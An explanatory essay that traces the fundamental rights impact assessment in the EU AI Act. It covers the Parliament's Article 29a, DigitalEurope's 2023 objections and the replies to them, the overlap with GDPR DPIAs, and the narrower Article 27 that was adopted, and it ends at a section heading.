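# DigitalEurope and the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU AI Act

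## The assessment that the European Parliament proposed in 2023

In a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), an organisation assesses, before first using a high-risk AI system, how that use may affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy, equal treatment or access to a court. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make FRIAs compulsory under the EU's AI Act, as civil society groups had asked. That October, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the technology industry, called the requirement duplicative in *AI Act trilogues* (2023) and asked lawmakers to reject it.

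### Background

The AI Act splits most of its duties between two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a bank, hospital or city council, uses the system under its own authority. Early drafts of the Act and many papers of the time call deployers "users", but the word did not refer to the people whose loans or benefits were at stake.

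The Act's strictest rules, short of a ban, apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a machine. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including public benefits and credit), law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show that it meets requirements on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), a paper by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups, providers do this checking themselves for most Annex III uses.

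EU law already required a similar assessment. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It has to describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures against them. The GDPR does not require it to publish the result. Annex III systems mostly run on personal data (CVs, faces, payment histories), so many deployers would have to carry out a DPIA anyway, and the dispute over the FRIA has largely been about how much it adds to the DPIA.

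DigitalEurope represents both providers and deployers of AI systems. In October 2023 it said that its members were 105 corporations and 41 national trade associations, and that it represented over 45,000 businesses. The corporate members included Google, Microsoft, SAP and Siemens, as well as Banco Santander, CaixaBank, ING and UnitedHealth Group. A bank that scores loan applicants with its own model is both a provider and a deployer, and a software company becomes a deployer when it uses AI to choose among job applicants.

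### Two drafts without the duty

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, then each adopted its own position, and the three institutions negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues.

The Commission's proposal contained no FRIA. The official text of the Parliament's amendments sets the Commission's wording beside the Parliament's, and the Commission's column is empty for the article on the FRIA. The Commission placed modest duties on users, who had to follow the provider's instructions, ensure that the input data were relevant and monitor the system. EDRi and its co-authors pointed out that users had no duty to analyse the effect on fundamental rights, consult the groups affected or act against harm. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*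 (2022) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the law through the Parliament, called the FRIA "a crucial point that is missing" in a committee debate in June 2022.

The Council did not add a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to its position of December 2022 either. When DIGITALEUROPE compared the two institutions' negotiating positions, it attributed the FRIA to the Parliament alone. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (2023) also treats the assessment as the Parliament's addition, and the Council as responding with options of its own.

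Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the idea to the human rights impact assessments that companies have long carried out on their projects, including one on a mine in Eritrea. He regards the FRIA as an improvement the Parliament won over the Commission's proposal, which stressed fundamental rights but failed to build them properly into its rules on risk.

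### Why civil society wanted deployers to assess

Civil society groups had asked for the duty since November 2021, when they published a joint statement signed by 115 organisations (later papers give 123). Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* (2021) contains the text. The signatories accepted that some of the risk of an Annex III system comes from its design, but argued that significant risks come from how an organisation uses it, and that the provider cannot fully assess those risks when it does its own check.

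EDRi and its partners gave the example of a facial authentication system. It may meet every technical requirement in the Act and still amount to disproportionate surveillance when a particular shopping centre installs it, with a chilling effect on visitors. The same holds for less visible systems. Suppose two city councils buy the same software for spotting benefit fraud. One has staff review the files the software flags, and the other stops payment until the claimant proves the software wrong. Claimants in the second city are much worse off, even though the software and its test results are the same in both.

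EDRi and its partners also argued that leaving providers to find and fix risks to rights would give large technology firms more power over public services, whether or not those firms had the expertise, resources or interest to do the job. Requiring deployers to publish their assessments, they said, would let people find out about a system and challenge it. There was already a precedent in the Netherlands, where the interior ministry had developed an impact assessment on human rights and algorithms for public authorities.

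The argument from context establishes that a provider's check is not enough, but it is less certain whether deployers would do better. Wolters Kluwer's commentators noted that many organisations may be unable to understand the risks of a high-risk system, let alone weigh them against several different rights. The campaigners had a partial answer in a draft article that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) proposed in *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022). Under it, deployers would use the information that providers must supply with a high-risk system, and would ask equality bodies, consumer agencies and data protection authorities for input. ECNL described the assessment as an add-on to the DPIA, with a broader scope.

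### What Article 29a contained

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position put the FRIA in a new Article 29a, and parts of it match ECNL's draft almost word for word.

The Parliament's proposal would have required all deployers, public and private, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for systems that are high-risk because of their use. It excluded AI in regulated products and, within Annex III, critical infrastructure. A hospital would not have needed a FRIA for an AI system that was high-risk only as a medical device, nor would a water company for software that controls supply. Small firms were not exempt.

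Each assessment had to cover at least nine things:

- the purpose for which the deployer will use the system
- where it will use the system, and for how long
- the categories of people and groups likely to feel the effects
- a check that the use complies with EU and national law on fundamental rights
- the reasonably foreseeable impact on fundamental rights
- specific risks of harm to marginalised people or vulnerable groups
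- reasonably foreseeable harm to the environment
- a detailed plan for mitigating the harms
- the deployer's arrangements for human oversight, complaints and redress

The Parliament added the last of these to ECNL's draft. It also dropped some of ECNL's points, including compliance with accessibility law and a catch-all for other harm to the public interest.

A deployer that could not produce a detailed plan to mitigate the risks had to refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the national supervisory authority without undue delay. This was the strongest provision in the article, though it depended on the deployer's own judgement. ECNL had wanted to bar a system unless there were "adequate steps" to mitigate the risks. The Parliament asked for a detailed plan but set no standard for it, and no authority had to approve the assessment before the system went into use. Supervisory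 authorities only had to take a deployer's report into account when they investigated risky systems.

The obligation applied to the first use. In similar cases, a deployer could rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, and it had to carry out a new one only if it considered that the nine points no longer held. ECNL's draft had required a new assessment for each new deployment.

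While working on the assessment, the deployer had to notify the supervisory authority and relevant stakeholders. It also had to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, "to best extent possible", and give the bodies it consulted six weeks to respond. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a longer draft by the same coalition, already included the six-week period. The Parliament's examples of representatives were equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, social partners (unions and employers' organisations) and data protection agencies. A deployer could arguably have met the requirement by writing to a few agencies, without speaking to anyone it planned to use the system on. Small and medium-sized firms could skip the notification and consultation. Public authorities could get an exemption in emergencies, where a judicial authority had allowed a system to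 be used before its conformity check was complete, in order to protect life and health, the environment or critical infrastructure.

The Parliament was much more cautious about publication than the campaigners. It required only two groups of deployers to publish a summary of the assessment, which would go into an EU database when they registered their use of the system. These were public authorities and gatekeepers, the very large platform companies that the Commission designates under the Digital Markets Act. The first six gatekeepers, named in September 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. All six appear in DigitalEurope's member list from October 2023, Alphabet as Google and ByteDance as TikTok. Other companies could register voluntarily. ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023), a reaction to the vote, wrongly stated that all deployers would have to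 register.

The Parliament's text was least clear on how the FRIA related to the DPIA. A deployer already required to carry out a DPIA had to conduct the FRIA "in conjunction with" it, but the Parliament did not explain what this meant in practice, for instance whether one document could serve as both. It added that the DPIA "shall be published as an addendum", without limiting this to public bodies and gatekeepers. A separate amendment required deployers of high-risk systems to publish a summary of any DPIA they had to carry out. Under a literal reading, an ordinary bank could have kept its FRIA private but would have had to publish its DPIA, which the GDPR does not require. The Parliament may have garbled the addendum sentence, since in the campaigners' drafts deployers would publish the FRIA as an addendum. Wolters Kluwer's commentators also found the links between the two assessments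 unclear and expected the negotiators to refine them.

### The statement of July 2023

The first trilogue took place right after the vote, timing that Fortune's *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (2023) called extraordinary. ECNL was pleased with the Parliament's text and thought it dealt with a large majority of the issues in the 2021 statement. The campaigners still asked for more on 12 July 2023, the date in Human Rights Watch's *EU Trilogues* (2023).

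The full list of organisations that signed the new statement is in Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023). It has 150 entries, but ECNL and the German association D64 each appear twice. The FRIA was the first item in the statement's first group of demands.

| | Article 29a | Statement of 12 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | All, public and private | All, public and private |
| Systems | Annex III uses, except critical infrastructure | High-risk systems, with no exception |
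| When | First use; an earlier assessment may serve in similar cases | Before each deployment |
| Publication | A summary, by public authorities and gatekeepers | The assessment, by every deployer |
| Affected people | Their representatives, as far as possible; smaller firms exempt | Affected people and civil society, "meaningfully", with no exemption |
| Registration of use | Public authorities and gatekeepers | Every deployer of a high-risk system, and deployers of any AI system in the public sphere |

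The difference in the second row may be only one of wording, since the coalition's own draft article had covered only Annex III uses and the signatories may have written "high-risk" as shorthand for them. The substantive difference was over publication. Article 29a would have required an insurer or a private employer to tell the supervisory authority and some stakeholders that an assessment was under way, but not to send anyone the finished document. The people on whom it used the system would have had no right to read it.

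The signatories made two other demands relevant to the FRIA. They wanted public interest organisations to be able to represent people whose rights a deployer had violated, and to lodge complaints on their own behalf. The Parliament had given individuals a right to complain, but ECNL regretted that it had rejected amendments that would have empowered organisations. If assessments had been published and organisations had been able to complain, a group such as Access Now could have read a deployer's assessment, compared it with what the deployer was doing and taken the matter to an authority.

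They also asked negotiators to remove the extra test that the Parliament had added to Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. Under that test, an Annex III system counted as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk could notify the authorities, which had three months to object. The FRIA applied only to high-risk systems, so if the provider of a recruitment tool made such a notification and no authority objected in time, none of the employers using the tool would have had to carry out an assessment.

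## DigitalEurope's objections in 2023 and the replies to them

DigitalEurope did not oppose the Parliament's version of the AI Act as a whole. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, called the text "a good basis for further discussions" in DigitalEurope's *'A text we can work with'* (2023), published on 14 June, the day of the vote. She welcomed the fact that companies could assess their own systems. She also thought it right that, for general-purpose AI, deployers of high-risk uses should have most of the obligations.

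One of her concerns was "two extra assessments", which she called an unnecessary burden. She apparently meant assessments of fundamental rights and of sustainability, since she argued that the Act already protected fundamental rights elsewhere and that other EU laws sufficiently covered sustainability.

Bonefeld-Dahl said that the burden would fall on "AI innovators", which made the FRIA sound like a duty on companies that develop AI. Article 29a would have put the duty on deployers, the organisations that use it. A council that buys benefits software, for example, is a deployer but not an innovator in any usual sense. Some deployers do build their own systems, and DigitalEurope had recently interviewed successful AI start-ups, which may explain the wording.

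### The paper of October 2023

DigitalEurope gave its reasons more fully in its paper of 16 October 2023 on the trilogues, though the FRIA took up only three short paragraphs of it. DIGITALEUROPE called the assessment "well-intentioned" but "merely duplicative", and made four arguments:

- Compliance with the Act already protects fundamental rights, on the basis of providers' risk assessments.
- The duty may be irrelevant to many systems, such as industrial and business-to-business ones.
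- The FRIA overlaps with the DPIA.
- It adds a substantial compliance burden "without significantly improving safety".

If the final text did require several assessments, DigitalEurope wanted it to let deployers combine them.

Supporters of the FRIA had already answered most of these objections. The fullest reply was *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023), an August 2023 legal opinion for the agency AWO. The opinion was not neutral, because Avaaz, the campaign group that commissioned it, wanted the FRIA in the Act, as Avaaz's *4 myths busted about Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIAs) for AI* (2023) shows. It predates DigitalEurope's October paper, so it addresses the general case against the FRIA rather than DigitalEurope's wording.

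### Providers' risk assessments

Article 9 of the draft Act required the provider of a high-risk system to identify and evaluate its risks, and to reduce them until the remaining risk was acceptable. The Parliament's version named fundamental rights among the things to consider. DigitalEurope reasoned that if the provider has done this, a further assessment by the deployer is "unnecessary at best". Its German member association, Bitkom, had argued much the same in July. Bitkom's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) describes the FRIA as "double regulation" that makes deployers confirm providers' results.

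Lawrence-Archer replied with the campaigners' argument that Article 9 is useful, but that a provider knows little about how each customer will use its system. One of the opinion's examples is a system that predicts how good a person is at solving problems. A games company could use it to set a new player's starting level, and a public employer could use it to sort job applicants. The effect on people's rights is small in the game but large in recruitment.

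This example is weaker than it looks because the Act classifies an Annex III system by its intended purpose. A provider that sells a system for recruitment knows about that use and has to assess its risks. The two councils with the same benefit-fraud software are a better example because they also use it for the same purpose. The provider can foresee that some councils will stop payments as soon as the software flags a claim, but it does not know which ones, how long their appeals take or how many claimants have no savings.

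The Council's draft would have narrowed the provider's assessment further. According to Bitkom's summary, Article 9 would cover only risks that the provider could reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. This would exclude a local council's decision to stop payments. Bitkom welcomed the changes that the Council and the Parliament had made to providers' obligations.

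DigitalEurope's paper also weakens its argument. In the section on requirements for high-risk AI, DigitalEurope asked that the risks evaluated "primarily" concern health and safety, arguing that fundamental rights are "more subjective and case-specific". If the negotiators had accepted this and rejected the FRIA, providers would have concentrated on health and safety, and deployers would have had no duty to assess fundamental rights beyond what a DPIA covered.

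Elsewhere in the paper, DigitalEurope wrote that risks "are often context and use-case specific" and that deployers "have a better understanding of the final use and context". These remarks were about foundation models and generative AI, which have many possible uses, whereas the provider of a benefits system at least knows what the system is for. But DigitalEurope reasoned that deployers' decisions shape the risks, and this is true of benefits systems too.

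The Federation of German Industries (BDI) had the same difficulty. Its *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023) rejects the FRIA as an "unjustified market entry barrier". It argues that the assessment adds nothing because the Parliament's version of Article 9 already covered fundamental rights. But it also objects to including those rights in Article 9, saying that nobody knew how to evaluate "such a broad and undefined requirement".

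### Industrial and business-to-business systems

DigitalEurope was right that a FRIA would be pointless for many industrial systems, but Article 29a already excluded most of them. It covered only the uses listed in Annex III, not AI in regulated products. Annex III does not include, for example, software that predicts when a factory machine will break down.

A manufacturer would have needed a FRIA for software that ranks job applicants or helps decide whom to promote, which can plainly affect workers' rights. It matters little that a system is sold business-to-business, because recruitment tools sold to companies still evaluate individual applicants.

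The argument is stronger in a narrower form, which is that Annex III covers some trivial uses. Lawrence-Archer gives the example of software that schedules job interviews, which counts as recruitment AI although setting appointment times is unlikely to put anyone's rights at high risk. CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, adds call centres that route calls to staff by language and railways that schedule staff according to their preferences in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023).

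However, the Parliament's significant-risk test in Article 6 already addressed such cases, and under it an interview scheduler would probably have needed no FRIA. DIGITALEUROPE supported this test and wanted to add a second condition, that the system make decisions itself or materially influence them. Either version would have exempted deployers from many irrelevant assessments while keeping the FRIA for systems that affect people's rights.

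### Overlap with the DPIA

DigitalEurope's case was much stronger here. Lawrence-Archer compared the required contents of the two assessments and found them relatively similar. The DPIA's description of the processing and its proportionality corresponds to the FRIA's points on purpose and on place and duration, and partly to its check of legal compliance. The DPIA's assessment of risks corresponds to the points on the people affected, the impact on their rights and the harm to vulnerable groups. Its measures against those risks correspond to the mitigation plan and the arrangements for oversight and complaints. By this count, eight of the FRIA's nine points, all except harm to the environment, have at least a partial counterpart in the DPIA.

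The differences lie mainly in when each assessment is necessary and what the organisation must do besides writing it.

| | DPIA under the GDPR | FRIA under Article 29a |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | The organisation that decides why and how to process personal data | The deployer, usually the same organisation |
| When | Before processing personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk | Before first use of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure |
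| Rights | "Rights and freedoms", in practice often privacy and data security | All fundamental rights |
| People | Mainly those whose data the organisation processes | Everyone likely to feel the effects |
| Consultation | Affected people or their representatives, "where appropriate" | Representatives, as far as possible; smaller firms exempt |
| Supervisory authority | Consulted if the risk would be high without countermeasures | Notified during the assessment; smaller firms exempt |
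| Publication | Not required | A summary, by public authorities and gatekeepers |
| If the organisation cannot deal with the risks | The authority can intervene | The deployer must not use the system |

The first gap Lawrence-Archer identified is that systems that process no personal data need no DPIA. For example, a police force might use anonymised crime statistics to decide where to send patrols. The system may send more officers to areas where police have already made many drug arrests, and where more members of ethnic minorities live. The opinion's other examples are a border agency that predicts where unseaworthy boats will appear, a railway that raises fares at busy times, and a navigation app that sends drivers through quiet residential streets.

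Not all of these examples support the case for Article 29a. Rail fares and navigation apps do not fit easily into any Annex III use, so their deployers would probably not have needed a FRIA either. The police and border systems are closer, since Annex III covers both areas, but only for certain uses. Lawrence-Archer also acknowledged that high-risk systems often process personal data, for instance to determine eligibility for benefits. The gap exists, but it probably affects a minority of deployers.

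A system can also be high-risk under the AI Act without its data processing being high-risk under the GDPR. The opinion gives two examples. The Parliament's significant-risk test would probably have excluded the first, the interview scheduler. Article 29a did not cover the second, a safety component in personal watercraft, because the component is part of a regulated product.

The more important question is how well DPIAs deal with rights other than privacy. The GDPR speaks broadly of "rights and freedoms". In 2017, EU data protection authorities issued joint guidelines explaining that this mainly means data protection and privacy, but may include other rights, such as free speech and protection from discrimination. Lawrence-Archer found that national guidance is often narrower. The French authority describes risks such as a bribed employee gaining access to files. The Irish authority's examples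 include improper disclosure and keeping data too long, but it does not mention discrimination by algorithms.

The opinion concludes that DPIAs do not reliably cover fundamental rights, but says that it cannot prove this. Organisations rarely publish their DPIAs, and there has been little enforcement or litigation over their contents. Guidance from a few countries is also limited evidence of what organisations write in them. If the guidance is the problem, data protection authorities could rewrite it without a new law. Article 29a had the advantage of listing the points on rights in the law itself, so a deployer could not treat them as optional.

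Lawrence-Archer also considered the FRIA stronger on procedure, which is mostly right given its rules on consultation and publication. But the opinion's comparison table lists the FRIA as "shared" with the supervisory authority, when Article 29a only required deployers to notify the authority. The GDPR is stronger in one respect, because a data protection authority can stop risky processing, whereas under Article 29a the deployer would judge whether its own plan was good enough. The Parliament also wanted deployers to publish summaries of their DPIAs, so some of the gain in transparency did not depend on the FRIA.

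The FRIA's written content largely duplicated what the GDPR already required, as DigitalEurope said. But the FRIA was not "merely" duplicative, because the GDPR had no equivalent to its duty to publish a summary or its ban on using a system without a mitigation plan.

### Cost and benefit

DigitalEurope did not estimate what a FRIA would cost. It also judged the benefit in terms of safety, an odd measure for an assessment of fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that rejects women more often than equally qualified men can violate fundamental rights without being unsafe in the ordinary sense.

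In September 2023, Avaaz replied that deployers would only need to build on the provider's assessment, and that finding problems early would save them legal costs and damage to their reputation. It also reported a poll of 800 people working in small and medium-sized businesses in Spain, in which 85.2% agreed that the law should require all companies to assess the effect on human rights before deploying high-risk AI, and 12.7% saw no benefit in such an assessment. The poll is evidence that the idea was popular, but it did not measure the time or money an assessment takes, and only one in three respondents were using or developing AI at work.

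Avaaz was too confident about the benefits as well. It said that the Top 600, a Dutch risk profiling system, had wrongly labelled people as potential criminals, and claimed that a FRIA would have prevented the injustice. The police would have assessed their own system, so a FRIA might have led them to change or abandon it, but the assessment could also have been a formality.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents wholesale finance firms, argued in *EU AI Act Trilogues* (2023) that deployers may not know enough about a system to plan how to reduce its harms, particularly since developers have to build in some of the remedies. A bank that finds bias in a credit model it has bought, for example, may not be able to retrain it. Avaaz suggested that a deployer could require the provider to fix the problem, or change its own use of the system, such as by leaving out data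 likely to cause the bias. These steps are sensible, but a small council may have little influence over a large software company.

AFME's alternative would have defeated most of the purpose of the FRIA. If the negotiators kept the duty, AFME wanted it to apply only to Annex III systems that the provider had judged not to pose a significant risk. For the riskier systems, the deployer would rely on the provider's assessment. AFME also asked the negotiators to delete the requirements for a mitigation plan, a consultation and a published summary.

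### CCIA Europe and Lewiatan

Not every industry association campaigned against the FRIA. None of CCIA Europe's 12 recommendations for the trilogues in July 2023 concerned the assessment. CCIA Europe did oppose duplicate legal requirements in general, as did 15 associations in a joint statement that CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2023) announced that September. CCIA Europe also wanted to remove gatekeepers' duty to register the high-risk systems they use. Gatekeepers would have published their FRIA summaries as part of registration, so removing the duty could have kept the summaries from the public.

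The Polish business confederation Lewiatan did not mention the FRIA in either of its papers on the negotiations, *EU AI Act* and *Remarks of the Polish Confederation Lewiatan on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Both associations may still have disliked the proposal, but it was evidently not a priority for them.

Both also argued that deployers are often in a better position than developers to meet the Act's requirements, because deployers decide what a system is for. They said this to move obligations away from developers, not to support the FRIA. Still, the Parliament had justified the FRIA in similar terms, calling deployers "best placed to understand how the high-risk AI system will be used" in a recital that AFME reprinted.

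### Combining the two assessments

The two sides were close on DigitalEurope's fallback position. Lawrence-Archer thought that requiring deployers to carry out the FRIA and the DPIA together would easily resolve the overlap. Article 29a already linked the two assessments but did not explain how this would work. A separate European Parliament amendment let deployers rely partly on their DPIA to meet obligations in Article 29, but it was unclear whether this applied to the FRIA, which was in Article 29a. DigitalEurope therefore had good reason to ask for explicit wording.

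A hypothetical council that scores benefit claims for fraud shows how much a combined assessment could save. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a year and the software flags 500. The council stops payment on all 500 until the claimants prove that they are entitled to the money, and 400 of them turn out to be honest. DIGITALEUROPE might have disputed that this system was high-risk, since it described fraud risk scoring as a "lower risk" use when discussing the proposed ban on social scoring. The example assumes that the system is high-risk, because public benefits are one of the subjects of Annex III and stopping a family's income is a serious harm.

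For the DPIA, the council would describe the data it uses, such as income, address and earlier claims, and explain why it needs them. It would assess the risks to claimants and list its safeguards, such as access controls and staff review. A careful council would also consider what happens to the 400 honest claimants, and whether the software flags some ethnic groups more often than others. A council that followed the narrower guidance might cover only leaks and storage periods.

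In the FRIA, the council would have to check whether the system complies with the law on fundamental rights, including equal treatment. It would consider people whose data the system might not process, such as relatives who depend on a claimant's income, and people at particular risk, such as claimants who struggle to read official letters. It would also explain how claimants can complain and get their payments restored, and assess any harm to the environment. In addition, the council would have to send the notification, hold the six-week consultation and publish the summary. It could not start using the software without a detailed plan to mitigate the harm to honest claimants.

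If the council wrote two documents, it would describe the software, its purpose and the affected claimants twice, and probably also the risk of false flags and the arrangements for staff review. A single document would avoid this repetition, but the council would still have to consult and publish. Those steps would probably take more time than writing the duplicated paragraphs, and they are also the steps most likely to make claimants aware of the system.

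## How the duty was narrowed into Article 27

When DigitalEurope asked lawmakers to reject the FRIA in October 2023, the negotiators were already discussing how to narrow it. The compromise they reached in December became Article 27 of the AI Act in 2024.

### The Council's options

The Council had seen no need for a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*, it relied on the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already required. DigitalEurope made much the same argument three months later.

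On 29 June 2023, Spain asked the member states for their positions on the FRIA and other disputed issues, according to a bulletin by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). One option was to move closer to the Parliament's position but drop the six-week consultation. Spain took over the Council's presidency on 1 July and negotiated on behalf of the member states. In a paper of 10 July, it asked governments how flexible they could be. In *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request*, Agence Europe took this as a sign that the Council might agree to the assessment, with adjustments.

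On 28 September more than sixty civil society organisations sent the negotiators an open letter, as Agence Europe reported in *'AI Act', some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*. The text, in Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law* (2023), calls for FRIAs on all high-risk systems, in line with Article 29a, and for public access to the findings. The signatories' main concern was the rule of law. They feared that public authorities, including the police, would use opaque systems without being accountable for them, especially in countries where the rule of law was already weak. This is a good argument for requiring public authorities to carry out FRIAs, but a government could accept all of it and still exempt private companies.

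The Council's next proposals did exempt them. Euractiv reported that the presidency circulated three discussion papers on 13 October, one of them on fundamental rights, to prepare for a trilogue on 25 October. Wolters Kluwer describes three options for the FRIA, which probably come from that paper:

- a duty based on the Parliament's version, but limited to matters that the rest of the Act did not cover
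- a wider duty, with deployers sending information to the authority on a template, such as an online form
- no separate article, with the assessment merged into the other requirements for high-risk systems

All three applied only to public authorities. The Council reasoned that private companies would have similar obligations under the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which was still under negotiation. That directive requires large companies to identify and deal with harm to human rights and the environment in their operations and supply chains. It is a poor substitute for the FRIA because it does not cover smaller firms or require an assessment of each high-risk system before use. In 2025 the Commission proposed to cut the directive back.

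Eurocadres, which represents professionals and managers, objected to another proposal by the presidency. According to Eurocadres' *AI Act being blunted?*, Spain wanted developers to carry out the assessment instead of workplaces, and wanted employers only to inform trade unions about new systems, not consult them. Eurocadres replied that an employer may modify a system or use it in ways the developer never considered.

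### From November to the deal

In November the European networks of equality bodies (Equinet) and national human rights institutions (ENNHRI) called on the negotiators to keep private companies in scope, along with the Parliament's list of what an assessment must contain and its proposed duty to seek input from outside bodies. Equinet's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* argues that FRIAs would give equality bodies evidence of how an AI system affects people. They need this evidence, which is hard to obtain, to enforce discrimination law against the organisations that use AI.

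By this time the institutions seem to have agreed on the principle of a FRIA. Members of the civil society coalition wrote in *EU AI Act Trilogues: Status of Fundamental Rights Recommendations*, on Amnesty International's website, that it was still uncertain whether private deployers would have to publish their assessments and how much say affected people would have.

DigitalEurope was now concentrating on other issues. On 23 November 2023, it and 32 national associations issued a joint statement, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*, which names two remaining sticking points: the rules for foundation models and general-purpose AI, and overlaps with sectoral laws such as the one on medical devices. It does not mention the FRIA. The associations may have considered the issue largely settled, or less important than the other two. The only compliance cost they gave, well over €300,000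 for a firm of 50 employees, was for placing an AI product on the market, so it concerned providers.

The institutions reached a deal on 8 December, after more than 36 hours of talks. The European Parliament announced that its negotiators had secured a mandatory FRIA, "applicable also to the insurance and banking sectors". The Parliament had wanted to include all private deployers and the Council none, so this was a compromise closer to the Council's position.

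### Article 27 as adopted

The European Commission's *Article 27* contains the 2024 text, from before the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026. That text has five paragraphs.

Under paragraph 1, public bodies and private entities that provide public services must carry out a FRIA for any Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure, which the Parliament had also excluded. Other private deployers need one only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

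Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, links the focus on public bodies to the state's primary responsibility for human rights. He suggests that credit and insurance are included because a wrong decision can significantly affect someone's life. This does not explain why private employers should be exempt, since a wrong decision about a job can do the same, and he lists hiring among the uses that affect people in this way.

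The assessment must describe six things:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to feel the effects
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints procedures

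The Parliament's nine points were a minimum, whereas Gill-Pedro reads these six as exhaustive. They omit the check for compliance with fundamental rights law, harm to the environment, and the specific mention of marginalised and vulnerable people. The opening of the paragraph still requires an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights, but none of the six points mentions those rights. This matters because Lawrence-Archer had argued that Article 29a was better than the DPIA partly because it made rights explicit.

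The change to the mitigation requirement is more serious. Article 29a required a deployer to have a detailed plan to mitigate the harms before it could use the system. Article 27 instead requires it to say what it will do once a harm has occurred. A council could start using software that wrongly stops people's benefits as long as it had written that it would repay them.

Mantelero reads the duty more strictly. He notes that Article 9 lets providers leave an "acceptable" risk, but that Article 27 contains no such standard. He concludes that high risks to fundamental rights are not acceptable, and that deployers must use the results of a FRIA to prevent or reduce them. A court might agree, but he infers this from what Article 27 leaves out, while the Parliament's ban was explicit.

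Paragraph 2 keeps most of the Parliament's rules on timing. The duty applies to the first use, and in similar cases the deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or an assessment by the provider. If something changes, the deployer now has to update the information rather than conduct a new assessment.

Paragraph 3 is stronger than the Parliament's version. The deployer must send the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority, whereas Article 29a only required it to notify the authority that an assessment was under way. Small firms are no longer exempt, but an exemption for emergencies remains.

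Under paragraph 4, if a DPIA already meets one of the obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" it. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, take this to mean that deployers may carry out the two together. This reading is reasonable, although the paragraph does not specify whether a single document is enough. The confusing sentence about publishing the DPIA as an addendum is gone.

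Paragraph 5 requires the AI Office to develop a template for a questionnaire, including through an automated tool, so that deployers can comply "in a simplified manner". The Parliament's article had no template. The idea resembles the Council's second option.

Other parts of the Act affect the FRIA. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in the EU database and include summaries of the FRIA and the DPIA, according to Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Private deployers, including gatekeepers, do not have to register. Police, migration and border authorities register in a non-public section. Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out that the Act's article on penalties does not mention Article 27, so there is no explicit EU fine for ignoring it, though the same article requires member states to set penalties for breaches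 of the Act in general.

The negotiators also kept the exemption in Article 6, which means deployers don't have to carry out a FRIA if the provider judges that an Annex III system poses no significant risk. The provider must document that judgement, but authorities no longer have three months to object.

| | Article 29a (2023) | Article 27 (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | All, public and private | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and life and health insurance systems | Weakened |
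| Systems | Annex III, except critical infrastructure | The same, but only two uses for other private deployers | Partly kept |
| Contents | At least nine points | Six points | Weakened |
| Mitigation | Detailed plan before use | Measures in case harm occurs | Weakened |
| No plan | Deployer must not use the system | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Consultation | Representatives of affected people, with six weeks to respond; smaller firms exempt | No equivalent | Dropped |
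| Authority | Notified during the assessment; smaller firms exempt | Receives the results, from firms of any size | Strengthened |
| Published summary | Public authorities and gatekeepers | Public authorities, with exceptions such as the police | Weakened |
| Earlier assessments | Can serve in similar cases | Can serve in similar cases | Kept |
| DPIA | FRIA "in conjunction with" it | FRIA complements it | Kept, reworded |

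Consultation remains only in recital 96, in the Act's non-binding preamble, which suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate.

### Four deployers under the two texts

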